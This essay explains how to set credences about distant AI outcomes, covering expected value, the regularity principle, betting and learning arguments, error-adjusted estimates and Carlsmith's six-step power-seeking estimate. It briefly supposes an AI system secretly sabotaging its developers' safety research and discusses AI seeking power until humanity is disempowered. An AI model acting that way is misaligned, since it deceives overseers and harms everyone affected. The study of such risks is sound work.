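# Setting credences about distant AI outcomes: avoiding both certainty and paralysis

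## Credences, stakes and the two ways to go wrong

Distant AI outcomes are possible effects of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) on the long-term future of humanity. One is human extinction before 2100. Others would leave people alive: a permanent loss of human control over human affairs, a single set of values that holds for millions of years, or vast populations of digital minds, which would run on computers and might have experiences that matter as much as human ones. Nobody can look up the probabilities of these outcomes, but governments, companies and donors already make choices that depend on them. Philosophers and forecasters have therefore studied how probable such outcomes are and how much a small probability should count when the outcome would be enormous.

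### Near questions and distant ones

Writers on the subject call the worst of these outcomes existential catastrophes, a term that covers human extinction and also any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) lists extinction as one of four classes. In the other three, humanity stagnates permanently, reaches technological maturity in a form that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reaches it in a good form and then ruins the result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a disaster that killed billions and brought down civilisation would not count as extinction if some people survived. A probability of extinction also means little unless the reader knows the period it covers and the assumptions behind it.

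*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects personal estimates from AI researchers, some of which show how much the time period matters. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and gave no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The percentages alone don't show who is most pessimistic, because Irving's might cover centuries and Williams's depends on a condition that may not hold.

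The period a forecast covers also determines whether anyone will find out if it was right. In May and June 2026, a standing panel of AI experts answered questions about both near and distant outcomes for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That question will be settled soon, and it nearly was two days after the survey closed, when the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because the company had already released the models. In an earlier round, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel also forecast both near-term scores on an AI benchmark and dates for far more general AI.

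The panel also considered an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and at 10% if it is rapid. Some of today's children will live to see whether it happens. But forecasters can't build a track record on the most distant questions, as they can on rain, because nobody now alive will learn whether a set of values lasted a million years, and no one would be left after extinction to check the forecasts.

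The case against putting off such questions is that events of the next few years could fix the answers. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives a personal estimate of over one in three that an intelligence explosion, in which AI drives a runaway acceleration of AI progress, begins within ten years. On this view, ways to make an arrangement last would then arrive in quick succession. For instance, if people or their AI systems divided up the star systems early on, the first division would strongly shape the final one.

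### Credence, prospect, value and utility

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain tomorrow is as confident of rain as of drawing a spade from a shuffled pack. Bostrom treats the probability of existential risk as roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence now available. He compares it to standing outside a cave that may hold a hungry lion. Even if the cave is empty, it is unsafe for someone who cannot tell.

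Every claim that a distant AI outcome will happen, such as "AI causes human extinction by 2100", is contingent, meaning that it is true in some possible circumstances and false in others. "Seven is a prime number" is not contingent, because no circumstances could make it false.

To get from credences to choices, decision theorists describe each option as a prospect: a list of its possible outcomes with their probabilities. The expected value of a prospect is the sum of the values of those outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

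EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares two charities. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves no one. If value is the number of lives saved, A has an expected value of 1 and B has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. B is ten times better by this measure, although a donor who picks it has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

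Expected utility is the same sum with utilities in place of values. An outcome's utility is how much weight it carries when a person chooses between prospects, which need not be proportional to its value, or how good it is. If a donor's utility is the square root of the number of lives saved, A has an expected utility of 1 and B has an expected utility of 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32, so she chooses A. She would switch to B only if it offered a 1% chance of saving more than 10,000 people. She may value the thousandth life as much as the first and just be cautious about risk. Standard decision theory requires a person to maximise the expectation of some utility function, but the further claim that this function must match value exactly is more contested.

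### How much is at stake

A 1% chance and 1,000 lives are enough for value and utility to favor different charities. Arguments about existential risk involve far more extreme numbers. Bostrom starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild, while killing them too would prevent everything humanity might have done afterwards.

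Bostrom then estimates the value of a small reduction in existential risk. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports one billion people at a time, there will be 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. (With ten billion people at a time, there would be 10¹⁷ lives.) Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is therefore worth at least 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, which is a hundred million.

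This is his most conservative case, since it leaves out space settlement. For biological humans spread across the reachable universe, he gives a lower bound of 10³⁴ years of life. If future minds run mainly on computers, the bound rises to 10⁵⁴ years of experience, equivalent to 10⁵² ordinary lives. He concludes that even if this last figure has only a 1% chance of being correct, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His inputs actually multiply to 10³⁰, so the published figure is too low by a factor of ten billion, but the numbers are so large that the error makes no difference to the argument.

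These figures depend on their assumptions. Bostrom assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Anyone who gives less weight to people who may never exist will get a much smaller figure. The Earth-only estimate also assumes that humanity, once past the present danger, lasts the full billion years. If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to last about five centuries, or about five billion lives at one billion per century, instead of 10¹⁶.

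A natural reply is that nobody can be sure later centuries will be so dangerous. Even a one-in-a-million credence that humanity lasts the full billion years adds 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives to the expectation, twice the pessimistic estimate. The arithmetic is correct, but the value of preventing extinction then rests mostly on a scenario to which the person gives one chance in a million.

### What to do with $3,500

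One option for a donor is to fund vitamin A supplements, which GiveWell (2021), an organisation that evaluates charities, estimates save a life for every $3,500 spent. That figure, from a guide last updated in November 2025, is an average over grants from 2022 to 2024, rounded up to the nearest $500. The figures for its other recommended programmes, which provide malaria nets, malaria medicine and incentives for vaccination, range from $4,000 to $5,500. The supplements go to children under five and cost about $2 per child per year, according to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, so $3,500 covers about 1,750 children for a year and, on average, prevents one death. GiveWell describes such estimates as "often highly uncertain" and expects future grants to achieve somewhat less per dollar. Still, many high-quality studies support the programme, and even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of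 two or three, it would still be a well-tested way to save lives for thousands of dollars each.

Suppose a donor has $3,500 and can either fund the supplements, saving about one life, or give the money to work on reducing the risk from AI. The second gift will almost certainly have no observable effect. Its expected value depends on how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe, which is separate from how high that probability is. The table shows how small a reduction would be worth as much as saving one life, assuming that value is proportional to lives saved and that a catastrophe would result in the number of lives lost shown in the middle column.

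| Lives that count | Number | Reduction in probability worth one life |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | about 8 × 10⁹ | about 1 in 8 billion |
| Future lives on Earth | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| Biological lives in space | 10³² | 1 in 10³² |
| Digital lives in space | 10⁵² | 1 in 10⁵² |

No experiment could detect a change of one in 10¹⁶ in any probability. But if the donor decides by expected value, the decision depends on whether the gift makes a larger or smaller change than that.

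### Certainty

A donor can escape this difficulty by being certain. People who say that AI cannot do something, or that doom is inevitable, often mean only that they are confident, but the literal meanings of these claims are credences of 0 and 1, respectively.

Some specialists also give answers at or near zero. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared the answers of AI models with those of 1,321 AI researchers who were asked in a 2023 survey for the probability that AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 5%. The middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%, so roughly one researcher in twenty, or more, answered zero or a number that rounds to it. Some of them presumably meant "too small to bother with". That rounding is harmless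 in ordinary talk, but it can do harm here, because a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives has an expected value of ten million lives, and rounding the chance to zero leaves all of them out of the calculation.

Both kinds of certainty also settle the $3,500 choice too easily. If AI has no chance of causing an existential catastrophe, spending money to prevent one is worth nothing, because zero times 10⁵² is zero. If the catastrophe will happen whatever anyone does, the money is also worth nothing, because it can't change the probability. The optimist and the fatalist therefore both fund the vitamin A without having to ask what research on AI risk might achieve. No later evidence can change their minds, because evidence can't shift a credence of exactly 0 or 1. This is one reason for the rule against holding such credences in contingent propositions.

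### Paralysis

A donor who gives up certainty risks the opposite failure, in which the credences are all suitably modest but don't lead to a sensible decision. This can happen in three ways.

Sometimes every option has the same infinite expected value, or an undefined one. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) considers a world with infinitely many happy and unhappy people, and so an infinite amount of both good and bad. Saving one more life adds only a finite amount of good, which leaves an infinite total unchanged. He thinks current cosmology makes such a world likely, but any probability above zero is enough to make the expected totals infinite, and then the supplements, the AI research and burning the money all rank equally. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis.

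Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, reaches a similar result while allowing only finite outcomes. He models a civilisation that spreads into isolated clusters, each of which may found new clusters or die out, and he leaves open whether life in them is good or bad on average. Enormous totals in both directions remain probable enough that the positive and negative parts of the expectation are both infinite, so their sum is undefined. Anyone who gives this model any credence, alongside more ordinary ones, ends up with an undefined expected value for every real option. Wilkinson considers this absurd and proposes a stronger version of expected value theory that may be able to rank the options again.

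Even when all the expected values are finite, the most far-fetched possibility can determine the choice. Kosonen extends her example by lowering the chance of success and raising the prize in proportion. A 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people still has an expected value of 10 lives, and so does a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷. By expected value, each beats saving one person for certain. A donor who reasons this way and picks AI research over vitamin A has no obvious place to stop. Someone can always describe a project with a millionth of the chance and a billion times the prize, and the donor must then move the money again. Evidence about child mortality or AI soon stops affecting the choice. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a large enough prize can outweigh a sure good, no matter how unlikely the prize is.

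The remaining kind of paralysis can arise without exotic prizes, when the donor finds that no number seems justified. Bostrom concedes that much of the next century's existential risk may lie in speculative scenarios to which no rigorous method assigns a precise probability, though he adds that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible. Suppose the donor cannot say whether $3,500 lowers the probability of catastrophe by one part in 10¹² or one part in 10¹⁸. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the gift saves 10,000 lives in expectation on the first guess and a hundredth of a life on the second, so it is either far better than the supplements or far worse. The gift might even do harm, for instance by helping a dangerous project, so the donor does not know whether it lowers the risk or raises it. Keeping the money does not avoid the comparison, because the donor has no better idea how to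 rank that option against the AI research.

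## Why no contingent possibility should get credence zero

The optimist and the fatalist who both fund the vitamin A break a principle that philosophers call regularity. It reserves credence 0 for impossible propositions and credence 1 for necessary ones. If P(H) stands for a person's credence in a proposition H, regularity requires

0 < P(H) < 1

whenever H is contingent. So "AI causes human extinction by 2100" should get more than 0 and less than 1. The ordinary axioms of probability do not demand this. They allow a person to give credence 0 to any contingent claim, provided that her other credences fit with it, so regularity needs arguments of its own.

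### What counts as impossible

Tang, in *Regularity Reformulated*, distinguishes versions of the regularity principle by the sense of "impossible" they use. The logical version allows credence 0 only for claims that contradict the laws of logic. This is too strict. Hájek points out in *Staying Regular?* that "Clinton is the number 17" contradicts no law of logic, but it is not unreasonable to give it credence 0.

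The metaphysical version allows credence 0 for anything that could not have been true under any circumstances, which resolves the Clinton case. But it is too lenient in other cases. Many philosophers hold that water could not have been anything other than H₂O. If they are right, this version would have allowed someone to be certain of water's composition before any chemist had examined it.

A third version is relative to the person, who may give credence 0 only to what she can rule out. Tang objects that if believing something false is enough to rule it out, a person may be certain that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE, even though her evidence is far from conclusive. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, uses a stricter condition, under which the person may give credence 0 only to what she is certain is false. But someone already certain that AI is harmless could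 still give extinction a credence of 0 without breaking this rule. Easwaran notes that defenders of regularity generally hold a further principle that prevents this, which is that a rational person may not be certain that something is false if it is in fact possible.

These differences matter for the hard cases below, but not for extinction by 2100, which is logically possible and which nobody has the evidence to rule out.

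### From strict coherence to Cromwell's rule

Regularity grew out of a theory about betting. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti called a person's credences coherent if they never lead her into a set of bets that is sure to lose. In 1955 Abner Shimony and John Kemeny proposed a stricter test, which *Strict coherence on many valued events* summarises as requiring that every prospect of losing come with a prospect of gaining. Rudolf Carnap's work on what he called "regular" probability functions drew attention to the idea and gave it its name.

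Two works from 1980 shifted the emphasis from betting to learning from evidence. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, required a reasonable person's credences to be regular before she has any evidence. Otherwise, he argued, she would "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". The statistician Dennis Lindley, in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, proposed much the same requirement as practical advice. He named it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 asked the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken.

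Lindley's rule is narrower than Lewis's. He states it for quantities that can take only a finite number of values, and he exempts logic and mathematics. For example, someone who has accurately calculated the millionth digit of π may give the other nine digits a credence of 0.

### The learning argument

The argument that Lewis and Lindley share has three premises.

1. When a reasonable person learns some evidence E, her new credence in H becomes P(H | E), which is the credence she previously had in H on the supposition that E is true.
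2. If P(E) is above 0, Bayes' theorem fixes this credence: P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).
3. For any contingent H, some possible evidence would give a reasonable person high credence in H.

If P(H) is 0, the numerator is P(E | H) × 0, which is 0 however strongly H predicts the evidence, so P(H | E) is also 0. She then starts from 0 when she gets the next piece of evidence, so her credence stays at 0. No evidence can persuade her, but by the third premise a reasonable person would be open to persuasion.

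The theorem is easier to use in terms of odds. The odds on H are P(H) divided by P(not-H), and evidence changes them by simple multiplication:

new odds = old odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the evidence is if H is true than if H is false.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are considering the claim that a widely used AI system is secretly sabotaging its developers' safety research. Ann's credence is 0, Ben's is one in a million and Cara's is one in a thousand. Investigators then find evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Later they find a second, independent piece of evidence that is just as strong.

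| Person | Starting odds | Odds after one finding | Credence after one finding | Credence after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 : 1 | 0 : 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 : 999,999 | 1,000 : 999,999 | about 0.1% | about 50% |
| Cara | 1 : 999 | 1,000 : 999 | about 50% | about 99.9% |

Ben stays one finding behind Cara, and with a few more findings they will both be nearly certain. Ann never moves.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In base 10, Ben's log odds start at about −6 and Cara's at about −3, and each finding adds 3. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that credences of 0 and 1 correspond to infinite log odds. Ann starts at minus infinity and stays there however many times she adds 3. On this scale, one in a million is about as far from one in a thousand as one in a thousand is from even odds, but zero is infinitely far from all of them,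 so rounding one in a million down to zero is a much bigger step than it looks.

Ann and Cara also have no way to settle their disagreement. Lindley observes that if one scientist is certain that something is false and another thinks it possible, no experiment can bring them to agree. If both start with a credence above zero, their views will converge given enough data.

A person can also hold a credence of 0 without noticing. Lindley imagines a scientist who is sure that a string of ones and zeros comes from something like a fair coin. After 100 zeros in a row, he still gives the next digit a one-half chance of being 1, because he gave zero credence to every kind of bias. If he had spread his credence over all possible biases, he would have learned from the 100 zeros. But he still couldn't have learned the pattern in a string that alternates between 0 and 1, because he would have left out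 the possibility that each digit depends on the one before. Lindley advises working with a simple model but keeping a little credence in reserve for its being wrong. A forecaster makes the scientist's mistake by extending a trend in AI progress and giving zero credence to the trend breaking.

Easwaran thinks the learning argument fails as a general proof of regularity. Bayes' theorem divides by P(E), so it gives no answer when the evidence had a credence of 0. Karl Popper and others have proposed theories in which conditional credences are basic and are defined even then. On those theories, a person can go from credence 0 in H to a high credence if she learns something else to which she had also given 0. Suppose a dart lands at random on a line. Her credence that it lands exactly at the midpoint may be 0, but if she learns that it did land there, her credence should jump to 1. Easwaran adds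 that if nobody can ever learn such an exact fact, it isn't stubborn to leave the credence at 0.

This reply doesn't help Ann. Her evidence consists of ordinary things like test results and leaked documents, and before seeing them she would have given some credence to their turning up. Pruss (2021), in *On two arguments for Bayesian regularity*, gives a voltmeter reading as an example of what can serve as evidence for beings like us. If every observation a person could make has a credence above 0, Popper's theory agrees with Bayes' theorem, so a hypothesis that starts at 0 stays there.

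### The betting argument

In an older argument, Shimony and Kemeny measure credence by the bets a person would accept. Nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction, so the bets are best understood as a way to show what a credence commits someone to. The argument needs two premises.

1. A person with credence p in H treats £p as a fair price, whether she is buying or selling, for a bet that pays £1 if H is true.
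2. It is irrational to accept a bet that she might lose and cannot win, when she is free to refuse it.

If her credence in H is 0, her fair price for the bet is £0, so she will sell it for nothing. She then loses £1 if H is true and gains nothing if it is false, so refusing could leave her better off and never worse off. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. Because the loss here is only possible, *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* calls this an almost-Dutch book.

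The same piece proves a more general theorem. If a person's credences imply a credence of zero for some possibility, even one she has never thought about, then there is a finite set of bets that she would accept at her own prices and that could lose her money but could not gain her any. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.5 that it will be both rainy and hot. She has never considered "rainy but not hot", but her two credences imply a credence of zero for it. She will sell, for £5, a bet that pays £10 if it rains, and buy, for £5, a bet that pays £10 if it is rainy and hot. If it stays dry, or if it is rainy and hot, she breaks even. If it is rainy but not hot, she loses £10.

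The proof is geometric, and the weather example can be drawn in two dimensions. Plot "rain" on one axis and "rain and heat" on the other, marking 1 for true and 0 for false. The possible kinds of weather form a triangle with corners at (1, 1) for rainy and hot, (1, 0) for rainy and cool, and (0, 0) for dry. Coherent credences are weighted averages of the corners, so they lie in the triangle, and strictly inside it if every corner gets some weight. Her credences are at (0.5, 0.5), on the edge opposite (1, 0), because she gives the rainy and cool corner no weight. The arrow (−1, 1), at right angles to that edge, gives the bets, which are selling one unit of "rain" and buying one unit of "rain and heat". She breaks even if the weather is dry or if it is rainy and hot, and loses if it is rainy and cool.

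People can make the same mistake about AI. If someone gives the same credence to "AI outperforms human experts in every field by 2060" and "AI does so and humanity survives the century", she gives zero credence to the possibility that AI does so and humanity does not survive the century.

Easwaran answers the betting argument by weakening its premise about prices. He says a person should gladly buy a bet below her fair price and sell it above that price, but her credence need not settle what she does at exactly that price. When a bet's expected value is 0, she can refuse it because she could lose and could not win. This blocks the almost-Dutch book, which depends on her accepting bets at exactly the fair price. The original Dutch book argument still works, because a bookmaker can improve every price for her by a fraction of a penny and still leave her with a sure loss.

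But someone with a credence of zero in H still has a problem at prices above zero, because for a penny she should gladly promise to pay any sum if H is true. If her credence were one in a million, a penny would compensate her only for a promise of up to £10,000. The philosopher Timothy Williamson illustrated the point with a bet in which the loser is tortured. Easwaran replies that the example would also count against small enough positive credences, since they lead to the same bargain. At one in a trillion, the penny covers a promise of £10 billion. The betting argument therefore shows what is odd about zero, but it supports the rule less than the learning argument does, because only zero makes learning impossible.

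### Fallibility, and why 1 is no better than 0

People also defend the rule on the simpler ground that anyone can be wrong. In Tang's account of this argument, credences should reflect the strength of the evidence, and a credence should be 1 only when the evidence is beyond dispute. The evidence for a claim that could be false is never beyond dispute, so no such claim should get a credence of 1.

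The last step has exceptions. I may be certain that I exist, or that I am having an experience of blackness while I am having it, although neither is a necessary truth. In both cases, the fact itself makes me certain of it. Nobody has that kind of access to the behaviour of machines that don't exist yet. People make mistakes in mathematics too, so the possibility of error arguably extends to mathematical claims, and Arbital notes that some would apply the rule to logical facts. A long argument may also contain a mistake, which counts against any tiny credence that depends on it.

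All of these arguments also apply to certainty that something will happen. Since P(not-H) = 1 − P(H), a credence of 1 in H is a credence of 0 in not-H. Someone who is certain that AI will end humanity is as fallible as someone who is certain it won't. Her odds are 1 : 0, and if she then sees evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if humanity survives, they become 0.001 : 0, so she is still certain. She would also consider £1 a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if she is right, although she could lose £1 on it and could never make a profit.

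### Infinite heads, darts and a world without thinkers

Critics of regularity point to possibilities that seem to deserve a credence of exactly 0, such as a fair coin landing heads every time when flipped forever. The probability of this can't be more than 1/2ⁿ for any n, because the first n flips would all have to land heads. That limit shrinks toward 0 as n grows, so the only real number the probability can equal is 0. Yet the coin could land that way, since every other infinite sequence is just as improbable and some sequence has to occur.

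The same difficulty arises without an endless future when a dart lands at random on a board. For every n, the chance that its centre hits the exact vertical midline is smaller than the chance that it hits a strip around the midline that is 1/n of the board's width, so the chance of hitting the midline must also be 0. Easwaran adds that any exact value of a physical constant within the range that experiments leave open could be the true one, but there are so many candidates that no particular value can get a positive ordinary number as its probability.

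Hájek's counterexample to metaphysical regularity is the proposition that no thinking thing exists. It could have been true, so metaphysical regularity requires giving it some credence. But anyone who has a credence is a thinker, so the proposition is false whenever somebody considers it, and giving it zero looks rational. This defeats the metaphysical version of regularity, but not the version that requires some credence only in what a person can't rule out, since each of us can rule this out. The coin and the dart are harder to deal with, because nobody can rule out an endless run of heads or a hit on the midline.

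### Infinitesimal credences

Lewis's solution was to allow infinitesimal probabilities. An infinitesimal is a positive number smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n. In the 1960s the mathematician Abraham Robinson showed how to build number systems, called hyperreals, that contain infinitesimals. If the endless run of heads has an infinitesimal probability, that probability is below every limit without being 0.

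Williamson published an argument in 2007 against the rule that no contingent possibility should get credence zero. In his example, coin A starts flipping at second 1 and coin B at second 2, and both flip once a second forever. Let a be the probability that A always lands heads, b the probability that B does, and c the probability that A lands heads on every flip after its first.

- a = b, because the two coins go through the same kind of sequence and the starting time shouldn't matter.
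- b = c, because from second 2 onwards the coins flip side by side.
- a = c/2, because A also has to land heads on its first flip.

Together these give a = a/2. Half of any positive number, even an infinitesimal one, is smaller than that number, so a must be 0.

Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*, maintains that this argument fails, and Parker, in *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability*, replies that Howson's objections fail. A related example in *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* needs no infinite sequence of events. A line runs from the centre of a dartboard to its edge, a second line lies one radian further round, and so on without end. No two lines coincide, because a full turn is 2π radians and no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns. Rotating the entire pattern by one radian in the same direction gives the old pattern without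 its first line. If a dart has any positive probability of hitting that line, even an infinitesimal one, it must be less likely to hit the rotated pattern than the original. But the two patterns differ only by a turn of the board, so a dart thrown with no skill should be equally likely to hit either.

Easwaran objects to hyperreal credences for a different reason. Mathematicians can prove that hyperreal systems exist, but only by indirect methods that don't produce a specific one. He argues that a person's credences depend on physical facts about the world, and that ordinary credences therefore can't have such a structure. He suggests instead giving the endless run of heads credence 0 and recording separately that the person has not ruled it out, so that credence 0 doesn't have to mean "impossible".

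He also shows that infinitesimals don't solve the problem of stubbornness. An infinitesimal multiplied by 1,000, or by any ordinary number, is still infinitesimal. If Ann replaced her 0 with an infinitesimal credence, she would satisfy regularity, but no amount of ordinary evidence would raise her credence to one in a trillion.

### Why the practical rule survives

The coin and the dart get a probability of 0 because each outcome is one of infinitely many equally precise alternatives. Ordinary claims about AI are much coarser. Extinction by 2100 either happens or doesn't, and there is no endless series of shrinking upper limits to force its credence down to 0. Lindley proposed his rule for cases like this. For continuous quantities, he asks only that no range of values get zero. A forecaster may give credence 0 to an AI system first passing some test at one exact instant in 2040, but not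 to it first passing the test at some point that year.

The debate about infinite cases remains open. In 2025, Thong showed that four claims about rational credence, at least three of which have had defenders, contradict one another. Forecasters don't have to wait for the debate to be settled. In *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, Pruss (2021) observes that infinite coin tosses and continuous spinners don't come up in scientific practice, and argues that ordinary probability theory can handle the zero-probability cases that do while preserving enough regularity.

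The proposition "no thinker exists" doesn't justify giving a distant AI outcome credence zero either. A person's own thinking refutes that proposition and also refutes "AI has already killed everyone", but it doesn't refute the claim that AI will kill everyone by 2100.

### What "not zero" leaves open

Regularity requires only that a contingent possibility get a credence above zero, so one in ten satisfies it and so does 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The AI researchers who put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 0% could comply by changing their answer to one in a trillion, and the rule wouldn't help them decide whether that was still too low. It can also make decisions harder, because it prohibits giving zero credence to the far-fetched possibilities that can leave expected values undefined.

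Avoiding zero does not guarantee that evidence can change a person's mind in practice, either. Pruss takes relativity theory as his example. H and E together can't be more probable than H alone, so

P(H | E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

If someone starts with a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in relativity, an observation she had given a one-in-a-million chance can raise it to at most 10⁻⁹⁴. To reach one half, she would need evidence she had given a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

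In principle, 34 independent findings, each as strong as the ones Ann ignored, would together be improbable enough. But real findings are rarely that independent. If there is even a one-in-a-million chance of a flaw in the investigators' methods that would produce all 34, then together they are at most about a million times likelier if the theory is true, and her credence again gets no higher than about 10⁻⁹⁴. Pruss adds that people can tell apart only a finite number of observations, and that each takes time to make. He thinks we should be able to confirm a theory like relativity before the universe runs down, and perhaps within a single lifetime, so 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is too low a starting point. He doesn't require that every proposition be confirmable. If the universe had contained 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ fair coin tosses and all of them had landed heads, nobody should expect to be able to confirm it.

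Regularity requires only that every contingent possibility get a credence above zero, but someone who wants to learn from evidence also needs a starting credence that isn't too small. For AI and extinction, the evidence has to persuade people while they can still act on it. Someone who starts so low that no evidence she is likely to see by then could worry her gains little from having avoided zero.

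## From "not zero" to a number: how AI risk is estimated and how reliable the estimates are

Anyone who puts the chance of AI-caused extinction at one in a billion probably bases that figure on an argument, perhaps that people could always switch a dangerous system off, or that no machine would bother to hunt down the inhabitants of every remote island. But the chance that the argument is mistaken is probably far greater than one in a billion.

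### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for such mistakes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the argument is sound. A report that calculates a risk gives P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's own reasoning holds. Readers want P(X), and the axioms of probability connect the two:

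P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, and a careful reader sees a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. Even if it is flawed, she thinks the catastrophe unlikely, again at one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

Her credence should be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a new calculation that cut the report's figure to one in a trillion would hardly change her credence.

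One in a thousand may be too kind to the report. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that the top journals get, and many flawed papers never reach the point of retraction. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time when they give drugs. An argument can also fail in several places. Its background theory may be wrong (T stands for an adequate theory), the model that applies the theory to the case may be wrong (M), or someone may have slipped in the calculations (C):

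P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

A reader who is 99.9% sure of the theory, 99% sure of the model and 99.9% sure of the arithmetic should assign a 1.2% chance that at least one of them is wrong.

Particle physics provides an extreme example. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the reasoning behind this figure is wrong, and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster if it is, the probability of disaster is about 10⁻¹⁸, which is still tiny but at least 10²² times the original figure.

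The correction raises the report's figure, even though a mistake could also have made that figure too high. Ord and colleagues point out that when the calculated risk is extremely low, practically any other value is higher. The same reasoning lowers credences close to 1. Suppose someone's argument implies that doom is 99.9999% certain, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and even odds of survival if it is. Her credence in survival should rise from one in a million to about one in 2,000. With the same chance of a flaw and the same even odds, an estimate of 10% rises only to 10.04%.

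The formula doesn't set a minimum for every credence. If a second argument reaches the same conclusion and shares none of the first's weaknesses, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the possibility of error then adds only about one in a billion to the reader's credence. Some catastrophes also remain wildly improbable when an argument against them fails. A mistake in a proof that the Moon won't hit Paris tomorrow would barely raise the chance that it will. Independent arguments are harder to find for AI. For example, two arguments that both assume people would notice a dangerous system in time will both fail if nobody does.

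### Multiplying the steps

Some people estimate AI risk by breaking the question into steps and judging each one, because nobody can calculate it from physics. Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first released in April 2021. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some task that confers power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make plans in pursuit of goals and understand what they would gain from power over people. He gives each of six premises a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

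| By 2070 | Probability, given the steps above | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
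| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities is valid even if the steps depend on one another, because each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. The weakness is that the inputs are uncertain. Carlsmith's lowest and highest plausible values gave results of about 1% and about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate was now above 10%.

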